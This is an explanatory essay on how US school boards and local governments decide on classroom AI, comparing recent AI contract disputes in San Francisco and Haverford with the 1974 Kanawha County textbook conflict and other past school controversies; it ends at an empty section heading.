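# Local democratic control of AI: what disputes over textbooks, sex education and school technology show

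## What local bodies can decide about AI, and three earlier kinds of dispute

Local democratic control of AI means that school districts, cities and counties, rather than state legislatures or the national government, decide where and how people use artificial intelligence. In the United States, school boards, city councils and county commissions make these decisions. They are small bodies whose members are mostly elected, and they meet in public and usually let residents speak before a vote. In 2025 and 2026 they dealt with classroom chatbots, police surveillance tools and sites for data centers (warehouse-sized buildings that hold the computers AI runs on). Their powers over budgets, land and lessons are much older than AI, and so were many of the arguments they heard. Americans have fought school boards over textbooks, sex education and classroom technology for about a century, and those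 fights are the closest thing to a track record for local control of AI.

### School boards, city councils and county commissions

A school board governs a school district, which runs the public schools of a town, a city or a county. According to Brookings (2016), New England's town selectmen first financed, built and governed the schools, and separate boards took over as populations grew. The United States had 13,335 regular districts in 2023–24, all but 32 of them operating, according to NCES's *Operational and student membership status of public elementary and secondary schools*. More than 82,000 people serve on school boards, according to The Journalist's Resource. About 93 percent of boards are elected, according to Ballotpedia's *School board*, though that figure comes from a 2002 report. New York City, the biggest district, is an exception. Voters elect the boards of New York State's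 689 districts everywhere but New York City and Yonkers, according to the state's *School board member fact sheet*. New York City's mayor appoints the chancellor who runs the schools, so the city's AI rules of 2026 came from the mayor's office.

Boards approve budgets and the larger contracts, so they can buy an AI product or turn one down. They set rules of use, such as which grades may work with a chatbot and whether teachers may grade with one. They also approve the curriculum, and many of the materials publishers offer now include AI. A board hires the superintendent, the district's chief executive, whose staff usually test products and bargain with vendors long before members see a contract. Members have little time to catch up. *A survey of America's school board members* (Perera, Valant and Zerbino, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,002 members conducted between October 2024 and January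 2025. Members said they spent the most time on financial planning and facilities, which were not the subjects they wanted to put first.

A city council passes a city's laws and budget. A county commission, which some states call a board of supervisors, does much the same for a county, including the land outside city limits. In most places neither runs the schools. Their distinctive power is zoning, the local law that divides land into districts and sets what owners may build in each. They also pay for policing, which gives them a say over surveillance equipment.

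### What state and federal law reserve

Local bodies hold all of these powers only as long as a higher government lets them. The encyclopedia entry *School Boards* explains that state constitutions make the legislature responsible for public schools, and that legislatures in every state except Hawaii have delegated running them to local districts. A legislature can take back the powers it has delegated or put conditions on them. Preemption is the legal term for a higher government's law overriding a lower one's.

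So far, states have mostly used this authority to make boards write rules. Ohio's law, reprinted in the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI Model Policy for Ohio Districts and Schools*, gave every district until July 1, 2026 to adopt an AI policy. Tennessee had set an earlier deadline, and K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported similar new requirements in Idaho, Maryland, Oklahoma and Virginia. Some of the laws also set specific rules. In Oklahoma, AI may not be the main basis for grades or discipline, and parents can opt their child out of AI tools that other students keep using. By June 10, 2026, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed 71 bills in 27 states on AI in classroom instruction, and 11 of the bills had become law. One West Virginia bill would impose the state's model policy on any district that failed to pass its own.

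The resulting local rules can include wording written outside the district. Montana's school boards association wrote boilerplate language on AI, and GovTech's *Montana School Boards Gradually Adopt AI Guidelines* (2026) describes boards in Missoula, Florence and Stevensville deciding how much of it to keep.

The federal government has a smaller role. Federal law bars the US Department of Education from directing curriculum, and the main federal student privacy statute, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, dates from 1974. Federal courts can overrule a board on constitutional grounds. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) the Supreme Court sided with Maryland parents who wanted, for religious reasons, to withdraw their children from lessons with LGBTQ-themed storybooks. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, though Education Week (2026)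 reported that some experts doubted the order's legal authority. Education Week (2026) found in August that the Department of Education had offered districts little guidance on the purchases that boards make.

### How AI reaches a local body

The simplest case is a contract for a new product. In January 2026 an official of the San Francisco Unified School District signed an order for ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for education, covering up to 12,000 users. San Francisco Public Press' *School District Approves OpenAI Contract* reported that the official signed before any board vote. Staff had put the item on the consent calendar for February 10, a group of items that members pass in a single vote without discussion. According to Mission Local (2026), board members noticed that someone had blacked out the price and raised concerns, and by the next morning the item was gone from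 the agenda. The district did not explain why, but it said the agreement would cost it nothing. California had no law that would have decided the matter either way, so the outcome depended on local purchasing procedure.

AI can also be added to software that a district already has, and then there may be no vote. In August 2026 Google turned on its Gemini chatbot by default for students under 18 in Classroom, its widely used program for assignments. Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* confirms the default and explains how administrators can switch it off. The change reached only schools that had already given students Gemini or a related tool, but several administrators learned of it afterwards, according to Torney's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. This is a critic's account, since Torney works for an institute of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy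 group that had rated the product a high risk.

Google Search gave schools even less choice. *Google's AI search features pose 'unacceptable risk' to children, new report finds* (Grabenstein, 2026) reported that in July 2026 nobody could disable the AI answers built into it. By late November, Los Angeles had disabled the AI summaries on school-issued devices, but Google was telling schools that using Search would require the AI features, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (ABC News, 2026). Other vendors present built-in AI as a convenience. Follett Software, which sells library and administrative systems to schools, says AI belongs in software that schools already trust, "not behind another contract".

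Some districts have tried to close this gap in their contracts. The AI addendum used by Prince George's County Public Schools (PGCPS) in Maryland requires vendors to report a new version with AI components within 60 days of its release. If the district cannot disable a new AI feature, the vendor must give notice in advance, and the district may reconsider its approval of the whole product.

A school board has little control over how students use AI on their own phones and laptops. Seven in ten teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to a Common Sense Media survey cited in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), and most district policies don't cover use at home. But a board can regulate what students hand in. Orange County, Florida, for instance, lets students use AI for research but forbids them to submit graded assignments that it produced, and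 teachers have to enforce that rule when they read the work.

The decisions cities and counties make about AI are often about construction. A company that wants to build a data center needs a building permit, and if the zoning already allows the building, staff can issue the permit without a vote by elected officials. If the zoning doesn't allow it, the company has to ask for a rezoning or a special permit, and a public hearing follows. Police surveillance tools come before a council as a purchase or a line in a budget, much as software comes before a school board.

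### Three earlier kinds of dispute

Textbook disputes concern what children should believe about their country, religion and one another. In the 1920s Christian fundamentalists campaigned against evolution in biology books, and around 1940 the American Legion and business groups attacked Harold Rugg's social studies series as hostile to private enterprise. Anti-communism drove the next wave of disputes. *A Familiar Refrain* (Laats, 2024) recounts how opponents of superintendent Willard Goslin's progressive program in Pasadena, California, made accusations of treason in 1950. The worst violence came in Kanawha County, West Virginia, in 1974, over English textbooks with multicultural themes. Conservative parents and national organizations usually opposed superintendents and teachers in these disputes, but civil rights groups also pressed boards to replace books that demeaned Black Americans.

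Sex education became a national dispute in the late 1960s. Several districts had introduced fuller courses with encouragement from the Sex Information and Education Council of the United States, founded in 1964. The John Birch Society, an anti-communist organization, and Christian Crusade, a ministry based in Tulsa, told parents that the courses undermined morality and parental authority. One of the best-known programs, in Anaheim, California, ended soon after opponents won seats on the school board in 1969. From the 1980s the dispute shifted to what the courses should teach, with religious conservatives pressing for abstinence and public health groups for instruction on contraception. In 1996 Congress approved $50 million a year for abstinence education. Many boards compromised by keeping the course and letting parents take their children out of it.

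Disputes over educational technology are more recent and have had less to do with ideology. inBloom, a nonprofit that stored student records for states and districts, opened in 2013 with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. Parents objected to their children's data being handed over, and inBloom announced its closure in April 2014. In the same period, Los Angeles planned to give every student an iPad, at a cost of more than $1 billion, but abandoned its contract with Apple after trouble with the devices and questions about the bidding. The objectors included liberal parents, teachers' unions and privacy advocates as well as conservatives, and they complained about data, cost, screens and the influence of rich donors.

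### AI in schools since 2022

School districts have already been through one cycle of banning AI and reversing course. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Los Angeles blocked it in December and New York City in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said the district was looking at a more permissive policy. In March 2024 Los Angeles launched its own chatbot, Ed, but shelved it three months later after the start-up behind it laid off most of its staff. Many districts then wrote guidelines that left decisions to teachers. Restrictions returned in 2026. In July, Katy, outside Houston, banned generative AI tools (systems that produce text, images or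 code on request) through sixth grade. On September 2, New York and Los Angeles both announced limits for the school year.

### How far the comparison holds

AI in schools, like textbooks, has a compulsory audience of minors. Children can't opt out of a chatbot their teacher assigns any more easily than an assigned chapter. The arguments are also about values as much as results. When he announced New York's limits on student AI use, Mayor Zohran Mamdani contrasted AI companies' profit motive with the purpose of schools. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education nonprofit Digital Promise, replied that poor children would lose out because richer families would teach theirs to use AI anyway. Better data on learning would inform that disagreement without ending it. But party lines are less clear than they were over sex education. Klein (2026) points out in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student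 AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, appeared to be in step with Utah's Republican legislature.

The biggest difference is that AI products change after approval. A textbook committee can read every page before it votes, but nobody can read in advance what a chatbot will write for a particular child. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), from the nonprofit curriculum reviewer EdReports, examined ten providers and found them adding AI features to established programs while citing research that often predated those features. The scan used the companies' public materials and tested no products, so it shows a lack of evidence, not that the features work badly. New versions of a model also behave differently, which is why Stephen Aguilar of the University of Southern California called for continuous evaluation in LAist's *California's two biggest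 school districts botched AI deals*. Sex education is a better precedent than textbooks because much of a lesson depends on what the teacher says, which boards could not inspect beforehand either. Boards relied on opt-outs, which are much harder to offer for a feature built into the search engine that the whole class uses.

Textbooks also collect no data about their readers. San Francisco's proposed agreement barred OpenAI from selling student data or training models on it, but did not specify which data the company would process. For questions about student data, inBloom is a closer comparison than textbooks. A textbook's content is also the same at home as at school, whereas a student at home can open a different chatbot with none of the school's settings. Los Angeles's moratorium covers only devices that the district owns.

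The difference in the number of suppliers between textbooks and school AI is one of degree. A few large publishers have long dominated textbooks, but a board that disliked one series could buy another. Leaving Google may mean replacing laptops, email, classroom software and search together. By late November 2026, districts were nevertheless considering leaving unless Google gave them a permanent way around its AI features, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). Textbooks are a poor comparison for data centers, which don't involve children who are required to be in class. Older fights over landfills and power plants are closer comparisons.

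Most of the record, old and new, is American. In Japan, the education ministry screens textbooks nationally before local authorities choose among them, so a parent who objects to a book's content has a different body to challenge. The American cases also overrepresent serious disputes, because historians and reporters write about the districts that had them. Boards approved far more books and programs without complaint, and little record of those approvals survives except meeting minutes.

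## How approval procedures set off disputes

Most adoptions cause no dispute, partly because few people outside the schools know that one is under way. The procedure takes most of a school year, and residents can take part only near the end. The violent 1974 dispute in Kanawha County, West Virginia, began with residents getting involved late in the process. A Pennsylvania school board faced a much milder dispute of the same kind in June 2026, when it bought two AI products.

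### The steps of a textbook adoption

West Virginia's rules for 1973–74 show how the steps of approval fit together, though details differ by state. According to Candor's *A History of the Kanawha County Textbook Controversy, April 1974-April 1975* (1976), textbooks for each subject came up for approval every five years. The superintendent named a committee of no more than five educators, and state law barred parents from serving on it. The committee had to choose the main elementary textbooks from a state list but could pick secondary and supplementary books freely. Kanawha County's English committee had four teachers and a principal, with twenty colleagues helping. They spent more than 2,000 hours reading books and hearing vendors' presentations.

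In March the committee gave the school board its list. Staff then put the books on display for about a month, one set in a room for board members and another in the county library for everyone else. After that, the board voted in public, and the superintendent had to send the adopted list to the state by April 15. Buying the books was a separate step, and the district had to finish it by July to have them in class in September.

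Residents therefore had two openings, the display and the board's meeting, and both came after the educators had finished choosing.

### Kanawha County, 1974

Kanawha County includes Charleston, the state capital, and the mining settlements in the valleys around it. One school district taught all of the county's roughly 45,000 public school pupils. The two fullest accounts of what happened there come from people with a stake in it. Candor was the district's director of research, and her office overlooked the place where protesters gathered. James Moffett, who wrote *Storm in the Mountains*, had edited one of the disputed series. He also relied heavily on Candor's dissertation, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their accounts were independent.

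The district had once consulted residents earlier in the process. In 1965 it added eleven of them to a curriculum council that advised the board through the superintendent. Officials picked well-educated community leaders and no miners or fundamentalist ministers. In spring 1973 several of these residents told a newspaper that the district's new self-paced lessons were confusing teachers. That July the board replaced the council with two bodies, one of educators and one of residents, and the residents could only advise the educators. Too few teachers applied, and neither body met until 1975–76. According to Moffett, miners and fundamentalists later suspected that administrators had wanted to silence critics. Administrators had proposed the change in November 1972, before the complaints, which counts against that suspicion.

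In mid-March 1974 the English committee recommended about 325 titles, at a cost of $450,000. The state had told districts to choose books that portrayed minority contributions to American life, and the list included work by Eldridge Cleaver, Malcolm X and other Black writers. Newspapers reported a quarrel over school hours at the meeting but did not mention the books. The committee's chairman told Candor that no board member visited the special room during the month the books were on display. Few residents went to the library to see them.

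Alice Moore, a minister's wife, had won her board seat in 1970 by campaigning against a sex education program. On April 11, four days before the state's deadline, she objected that members had had too little time to review the books and that some of them used dialect. The board adopted the list anyway, but she persuaded it to delay the purchase and keep the right to remove titles. She then took books home and read them.

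At a special meeting on May 23, teachers defended their choices and Moore called the books "trashy, filthy and too one-sided." A television station endorsed the books in six editorials, shown on newscasts that reached about 90,000 households, which made much of the county aware of the dispute. Moore toured churches with a box of the books, and a mothers' club passed around copies with the offending passages marked and clipped. When Moore's own marked copies were displayed at a local library in late June, they drew considerably more interest than the full collection had in March. Opponents also handed out an estimated 50,000 fliers with twelve excerpts, eight of them without author or title.

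Almost 1,000 people came to the board's meeting on June 27, and about half of them stood outside. Opponents presented a petition with more than 12,000 signatures. That evening's newspaper had already reported that three of the five members thought nearly all the books were excellent. The board president, Albert Anson, opened the meeting by announcing that it was not a public hearing. Sixteen people spoke, ten of them for the books. The board then voted 3–2 to buy everything except eight titles. Anson voted with the majority. He had lost his seat in the May election, but state law kept him in office until January.

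The Charleston Gazette wrote in July that the issue was "mercifully over," but opponents spent the summer planning a school boycott and picketing stores run by a company whose president had voted for the books. Estimates of attendance at the Labor Day rally that launched the boycott range from just over 200 (Candor) to 8,000 (Moffett), and a newspaper headline that Candor cites gives 2,000. When school opened the next day, about 9,000 of the 45,000 pupils stayed home. Some of their parents did not object to the books but were afraid of the boycotters.

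By then new fliers were circulating with pages from a sex education book, including a demonstration of how to use a condom, and excerpts from Kate Millett's *Sexual Politics*. The district had adopted neither book. Superintendent Kenneth Underwood sent the adopted textbooks home so that parents could check, and some who could not find the passages accused the schools of sending the wrong books.

Moffett counts 3,500 miners who refused to cross the parents' picket lines in the first week. Pickets closed other businesses, and city bus drivers stopped work, stranding about 11,000 riders. On September 11 the board withdrew the books for thirty days so that eighteen residents could review them. The Reverend Marvin Horan signed the agreement for the protesters, then repudiated it that night before a crowd that wanted the books removed permanently. Gunfire wounded two men near picket lines that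 week, and Underwood closed every school for four days. In October attackers dynamited one elementary school, and firebombed and later dynamited another. They also set off about fifteen sticks of dynamite at the board's offices, less than an hour after a meeting. The state police did not commit themselves fully until mid-November.

By then the reviewers had split. Most wanted nearly all the books back, while a breakaway group filed almost 500 pages of objections. On November 8 the board voted 4–1 to return the books to classrooms, except for the elementary series, *Communicating*, and the advanced high school volumes of Moffett's *Interaction*, which went to school libraries. It also agreed that no student would have to use a book their parents objected to on moral or religious grounds. When principals sent out permission forms for *Communicating*, seven in ten parents at 30 elementary schools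 refused it. At Midway, a school that had been attacked twice, 6 of 355 parents approved.

In the autumn of 1975, the board put *Communicating* back in classrooms and nobody protested. Underwood had left, and a jury had convicted Horan of conspiracy in the school bombings.

### The effect of late notice

By Candor's account, the district had followed state law and its own rules. One of the television editorials even recommended giving board members the list at least thirty days before the April deadline, which the district had just done. More time would probably have made little difference, because a volunteer reviewing 325 unmarked books would have had to repeat work that had taken 25 educators months. Moore marked passages with paper clips, which cut the task to a few minutes. But by the time the marked copies reached most people, the board had adopted the books and a newspaper was predicting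 how it would vote on buying them.

The protest also depended on people believing that the decision could still be undone. Separating adoption from purchase had given opponents eleven weeks to organize. After June, they expected Douglas Stump, who had beaten Anson, to reverse the 3–2 vote when he took his seat. Candor thinks that this expectation kept the protest alive, and the legislature later moved the seating of new members from January to July. The board was in a difficult position because the decision looked settled to people who had had no say in it, yet they could see a way to reverse it.

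Involving residents earlier also caused disputes. The board set up a screening committee of fifteen residents and five teachers for the next adoption, in social studies. In February 1975 the committee rejected parts of all four elementary series under consideration. The state superintendent ruled that its objections could not bind the educators' committee. After the board changed its policy to match the ruling, eleven of the screeners resigned, one calling the work "an exercise in futility." The board still adopted a social studies series, with only Moore voting against it and little public reaction. The new procedure may have helped limit the reaction, but residents were also worn out.

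### Other explanations for Kanawha County

Many people who lived through the dispute thought it had little to do with procedure. Class and region are the strongest alternative explanations. The district had closed more than fifty schools in ten years, many of them in small rural communities that it had barely consulted, and rural residents seldom won seats on the board. In a newspaper poll of 386 voters that September, 41 percent opposed the books and 27 percent supported them. Opposition was heaviest in the mining country of the Upper Kanawha Valley, and support was among the strongest in the better-off hills of Charleston.

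Religious divisions largely matched the geographic ones, which makes the two hard to separate. Fundamentalist ministers led the protests, and people from more than thirty rural churches attended the June meeting. Episcopal, Catholic, Jewish and other clergy in Charleston defended the books. The most common objection among opponents in the poll was that the books were against religion, though fewer than a quarter of them gave that reason.

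Race also played a part. Moore complained in May that the books gave the views of Black people and nothing of white middle-class values, and in November more than 100 men, some reportedly armed, gathered on a false rumor that carloads of Black supporters of the books were coming. But racial hostility alone does not explain the opposition to the elementary books. *Communicating*, the series that met the most resistance, was for young children, and the fliers attacked the elementary books for making Bible stories look like myths.

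National textbook critics sent Moore material after the April vote, and a lawyer from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, arrived in late September. The boycott and the strikes had already happened by then. One protest leader, the Reverend Charles Quigley, told Candor he doubted that more than 100 local people would still have been involved by late November without outsiders. On this evidence, outside money and lawyers did more to prolong the dispute than to cause it. The miners may also have had their own reasons to strike, since their contract was about to expire and a strike would run down the coal companies' stockpiles.

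All of these divisions were years old in 1974. They help explain who joined the protest and how angry they were, and the adoption helps explain why it broke out when it did. The county's earlier fight over sex education is the strongest evidence that procedure explains little more than the timing. The old curriculum council, with its eleven residents, had studied that program for two years and approved it unanimously, and Moore still won an election by attacking it. Early consultation did little good when it left out the likely objectors. Every other county in West Virginia worked under the same adoption law, and none had a dispute on this scale. Late notice seems to set off a dispute only when there is an existing grievance and someone willing to publicize it.

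### Haverford Township, 2026

In June 2026 the school board of Haverford Township, outside Philadelphia, voted 5–3 for one-year contracts with two vendors. School AI, which costs $12,999, provides chatbot "tutors" for students. Brisk, which costs $22,260, drafts quizzes and feedback on student work for teachers. Some parents said the proposal caught them off guard, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Haverford parents are worried about chatbots in classrooms*. Patrick Burland, who has two children in the district, complained to the board that his younger child's end-of-year parties had needed many permission slips. "Apparently, sugar requires a signature, but cognitively rewiring her brain does not," he said.

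Events followed much the same order as in Kanawha County. The district had considered AI for years and had consulted teachers, partly through a working group, before it brought the contracts to the board. Parents became involved at the vote, and the Inquirer mentions no earlier period in which they could try the products.

But the AI was already in use. Administrators said they wanted to stop staff from moving between free products, and that 97 teachers had the free version of Brisk. One parent said a teacher had told her child's class to upload essays to an AI tool for feedback. A textbook committee chooses books before pupils use them, whereas Haverford's board was partly deciding whether to bring existing use under contract. This gave supporters a practical argument, because rejecting the contracts would not have removed AI from the schools. Parents had also missed the first decision to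 use AI, because individual teachers had made it without any meeting.

Some board members knew little more than the parents. Dave Schwartz said he supported teaching children about AI but could not vote for something he did not understand, because the district had not explained how it would use the tools. Chris Shelton asked about School AI's chatbots that play historical figures. The company had acknowledged a year earlier that its Anne Frank character left out critical details about the Nazis' part in the Holocaust. The district's technology director, Robert Anderson, replied that Haverford could potentially leave that feature unused. Burland doubted that anyone would have considered switching the chatbots off if the question had not come up. If he was right, the most useful part of the review came at the last step, and only because a board member had heard of a fault found elsewhere.

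Opponents were organizing on social media when the Inquirer reported on the vote, and the dispute had none of the scale or violence of the one in Kanawha County. The short contracts may help the board. A textbook adoption in West Virginia bound the district for five years, while Haverford will have to decide again within a year if it wants to keep the products. Parents who missed the first vote know roughly when the next is due, which gives them a date to organize around, as Stump's arrival did for the protesters in 1974, but also a reason to wait for a meeting.

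### When AI arrives as an update

An update that adds AI to existing software skips almost the whole approval sequence. No committee compares the new feature with alternatives, and nobody recommends it, displays it or votes on it. The only approval on record is for the earlier version. The only remaining control is a setting or filter that the technology staff manage.

The public then gets involved after students have started using the feature. *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens* (Kelleher, 2026) reports that in December 2026 a member of Chicago's school board asked for an update at a committee meeting, and the district's chief information officer promised to filter the AI summaries out of Google Search. Some organizers are trying to restore the missing steps. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) gives its members sample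 resolutions that a school committee, the state's term for a school board, could pass to create an approval policy for AI. The union is an advocate in this debate and wants AI kept out of public schools until people fully understand the risks.

Hardly anyone came to the display in Kanawha County, which suggests that losing the display matters less than losing the recommendation or the vote. A recommendation obliges named people to give their reasons, and they can be questioned about them, as the English teachers were on May 23. A scheduled vote gives a doubtful board member something to delay. Moore could hold up the purchase only because it was on the agenda.

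A district could still put an AI product on display, but the display would have to work differently because visitors who type questions into a chatbot see only a sample of its answers, and the next visitor may get a different answer to the same question. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in one conversation out of 1,000. If visitors hold 200 conversations with it, the chance that at least one includes such an answer is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If students then hold 50,000 conversations in a year, the district should expect about 50 such answers. Testers would need roughly 3,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, assuming they ask the kinds of things students ask.

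An open trial would therefore be useful mainly for showing parents what the product is like. To find rare faults, staff would have to ask it a fixed list of questions, including awkward ones, many times and publish the answers with a count of the bad ones. They would also need to record the version and settings they tested, such as whether the historical characters were switched on. The results would go out of date whenever the vendor changed the model.

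Published transcripts would also help when a complaint spreads. In 1974 a parent with a flier could look for the passage in the book, though some who did refused to believe they had the right book. Neither a parent nor the district can check a screenshot of a chatbot's answer by asking the question again, because a different reply would not show that the screenshot was false. Unless the school or the vendor has kept a record of the conversation, the board cannot send parents the original text, as it could with a page from a book.

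## Who organizes, who votes and who stays away

When the Kanawha County board met in June 1974, the opponents' petition had more than 12,000 names, almost 1,000 people came, sixteen spoke and five board members voted. The kind of person taking part also changed at each step. Organizers write petitions and find the passages they object to, and some of them live in another state. Speakers are residents who can spare an evening and are willing to speak in public. Voters choose the board, sometimes years before the dispute and often with other issues in mind. A board facing a full room has to guess whether it is hearing from most of the district or from one well-organized part of it.

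### Who votes

Most school board elections draw few voters, partly because of when they take place. In the early twentieth century, Progressive reformers moved many of these elections away from November of even-numbered years and took party labels off the ballot. They said they wanted to protect schools from party patronage. In *Who's on Board?*, Houston and Hartney (2025) point out that the changes also weakened the urban political machines that had brought immigrants to the polls. Many races today have only one candidate.

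Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2021), in *The Democratic Deficit in U.S. Education Governance*, compared voters in school board elections with the children in the schools. They combined official turnout records from four states, which list who voted but not how, with the commercial data that campaigns use to estimate voters' race, income and other traits. The voters differed considerably from the students, most of all in places where most residents are not white and in districts with the largest achievement gaps between racial groups. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because children can't vote and adults without children can. The study compared demographics, not opinions, so it does not show that voters wanted something students' families opposed. But it does mean that a board can represent its voters faithfully and still know little about the households that use its schools.

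Low turnout also makes organizing more effective. A group that brings 500 extra supporters to the polls supplies a quarter of the vote if 2,000 people turn out, but 5 percent if 10,000 do. In Kanawha County, Alice Moore, a determined critic, won a board seat in a single-issue campaign four years before the textbook vote.

Disputes can attract voters. The economist Brian Jacob examined 4,300 school board elections between 2018 and 2022 and found more competition and higher turnout after the pandemic began, according to *Education Governance and Race* (Anglin, Christian and colleagues, 2025). It also cites a study of every school board election in Ohio, which found that campaigns about critical race theory, pandemic rules and parental control were most common in right-leaning districts and in districts where the white population was falling.

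### Who sits on the board

Houston and Hartney surveyed more than 5,000 school board members in 3,093 districts and linked their answers to district data. Members were more likely than the public to be white and to have a college degree. Since 2001 the white share of the US population has fallen by 10 percentage points, while the white share of board members has risen. Small rural districts explain part of the difference, because they are mostly white and each has its own board, but a difference remains after adjusting for district size.

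School board members have about the same mix of Democrats and Republicans as the country. When members are weighted by the number of students they serve, however, 55 percent are Democrats, compared with 43 percent of the public, so the typical student attends school under a board that leans left.

Members and the public were fairly close on the disputes over race and gender that are often in the news. They were much further apart on charter schools, which 59 percent of members and 36 percent of the public opposed. The Fordham Institute, which published the survey, supports charter schools and oversees some in Ohio, so it had an interest in that result. The other large gap may matter more for AI. Three-quarters of members gave their own district an A or a B, while about half of the public graded its local schools that highly. The comparison isn't exact, because the public's answers came from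 a 2022 poll.

A school board member who thinks the district is doing well has less reason to question staff who recommend a chatbot. RAND, a research organization, found a similar split over AI in its 2025 surveys. Sixty-one percent of parents and 55 percent of high school students thought that more AI use for schoolwork would harm students' critical thinking, but only 22 percent of district leaders agreed.

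### How heated the meetings are

In 2021, more than 250 people signed up to speak at a school board meeting in Loudoun County, Virginia. The board cut the meeting short, and police arrested a man. Meetings like this gave school boards a reputation for uproar. Two large studies have since tested that reputation, and their results seem to conflict.

Anglin and colleagues collected 40,316 sets of minutes for 2018 to 2022 from 500 districts, drawn at random within groups defined by size and the 2016 Republican vote. They split the minutes into 150-word passages and sorted them with a language model, after checking its judgments against passages that research assistants had labeled by hand. The model found 90 percent of the passages the assistants had marked as opposing racial equity or diversity efforts, and it was right in 87 percent of the cases it flagged.

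Such opposition appeared in 1 percent of the minutes, reaching 3 percent in 2021, when activists campaigned against critical race theory. About a quarter of the minutes mentioned race, mostly because an official had said something favorable or neutral, and even a note about Black History Month counted. By a rougher count, finance came up in 84 percent of meetings. Opposition rose more in public comment in politically mixed districts, where the share of meetings with opposing statements went from half a percent to 5 percent in the summer of 2021.

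The other study found more conflict. *Are School Board Meetings Really Getting More Heated?* (Blad, 2025) describes how Tyler Simko and co-authors transcribed YouTube videos of about 100,000 meetings in 1,600 districts from 2010 to 2023. They counted 25 words that people use when angry about any topic, such as "disgusted", "ridiculous" and "furious", and called a meeting high-conflict if these words appeared more than eight times. Of the 25 most conflict-filled months since 2015, 21 came in or after January 2020.

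The studies disagree partly because they counted different things and used different records. A shouting match over a football coach would add to a count of angry words but not to a count of discussions about race. Minutes are a clerk's summary, and may record a two-minute outburst only as a speaker's name. Anglin and colleagues applied their method to both minutes and video transcripts, and for 2021 they found race discussed in 68 percent of the transcripts but only 27 percent of the minutes. Some of that gap comes from comparing different sets of districts. The researchers also found that minutes capture a long discussion of race more reliably than a brief remark.

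In the video study, Simko and his co-authors set the cutoff for a high-conflict meeting at the 75th percentile of their own data, so roughly a quarter of meetings would qualify even if everyone had been polite. The measure is therefore useful for tracking when and where tempers rose, but much less useful for judging how angry an ordinary meeting is. It may also rate a long, mildly irritable meeting as worse than a short, furious one. Blad reports that only 6 percent of districts had a high-conflict meeting, which is hard to reconcile with this cutoff, because those roughly 100 districts would have to have held a quarter of all the meetings.

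Both studies found that conflict peaked in 2021 and clustered in a minority of districts, often suburban ones. Haverford, where parents objected to the AI contracts in June 2026, is the sort of district where these conflicts occurred, so its dispute is weak evidence of how most of the country's 13,000 boards will respond to a similar contract.

People with quite different complaints have also used public comment. Anglin and colleagues cite observers who, in 2017 and 2018, watched parents and advocates in one majority-white district use it to describe racist treatment of Black children. Some advocates ran over the time limit or spoke from the audience as an act of resistance.

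The format of a school board meeting can affect whether people come back. In a 2021 experiment, *Does the Meeting Style Matter?*, the political scientist Jonathan Collins showed each participant a meeting with no public participation, one in which residents spoke, or one in which residents spoke and board members discussed the matter with them. People who saw either kind of meeting with public participation were more willing to attend one in future, but only the version with discussion increased their trust in local officials. Collins measured what people said they would do, and attending an evening meeting takes more effort than answering a survey. Ordinary public comment is closest to the second version, since residents get a few minutes each and members usually don't answer. On this evidence, it may bring in more people without increasing their trust in the board.

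### National networks and local objectors

Many people who spoke at textbook meetings had help from far away. Mel and Norma Gabler, a couple in east Texas, began reviewing textbooks in 1961 after their son showed them his American history book. Texas was a good place to start because a state committee decided which books districts could buy with state money, and publishers often changed a book for the whole country to avoid losing such a large customer. Residents could also file written objections and argue them at hearings, and until the early 1980s the rules let people testify against a book but not for it.

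In the 1970s the Gablers turned this work into an organization, Educational Research Analysts, which they ran from their home. Parents anywhere could send them a book's title and get back a review listing objections page by page. One of their best-known complaints was that a fifth-grade history textbook gave Marilyn Monroe more space than George Washington. The Gablers were among the critics whose material reached Moore after the April vote in Kanawha County.

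The Gablers' reviews saved local objectors the hardest part of the job, which was reading the books. They also let a few people with firm views shape arguments in hundreds of districts whose teachers and voters they had never met. But someone in the district still had to take the review to a meeting and persuade neighbors to care. In the recent video study, Simko and his co-authors reached a similar view of today's boards. They concluded that national issues do reach local meetings, but that talk of "puppet masters" directing angry parents is too simple.

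The campaign against *Man: A Course of Study* spread from local boards to Congress. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funded this social science course for children of about ten, and the psychologist Jerome Bruner led its early development. Pupils watched films about salmon, herring gulls, baboons and the Netsilik Inuit of Arctic Canada, and discussed what makes human beings human. The Netsilik material included accounts of killing newborns and leaving old people to die in times of hunger. Critics said that by presenting these practices without condemning them, the course taught children that no moral rule holds everywhere. Its developers answered that children would learn how people in very different conditions solve the same problems.

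In 1970 a minister in Lake City, Florida, whose daughter was taking the course, attacked it on local radio. His material helped opponents in Phoenix the following year. By the mid-1970s about 1,700 schools were using the course, and an Arizona congressman, John Conlan, had begun opposing it in Washington. Conlan argued that the federal government should not develop and promote a curriculum, an objection that also appealed to people who didn't mind the material on the Netsilik. In 1975 the House narrowly rejected Conlan's proposal to require Congress to review such courses, but the foundation stopped funding this one anyway, and sales fell sharply.

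Districts where nobody had complained also lost that support. Opponents who couldn't win over every school board had found one federal agency that all those districts depended on. AI companies are a similar target, because one change to a product can affect every district that uses it.

### The coalitions against classroom AI

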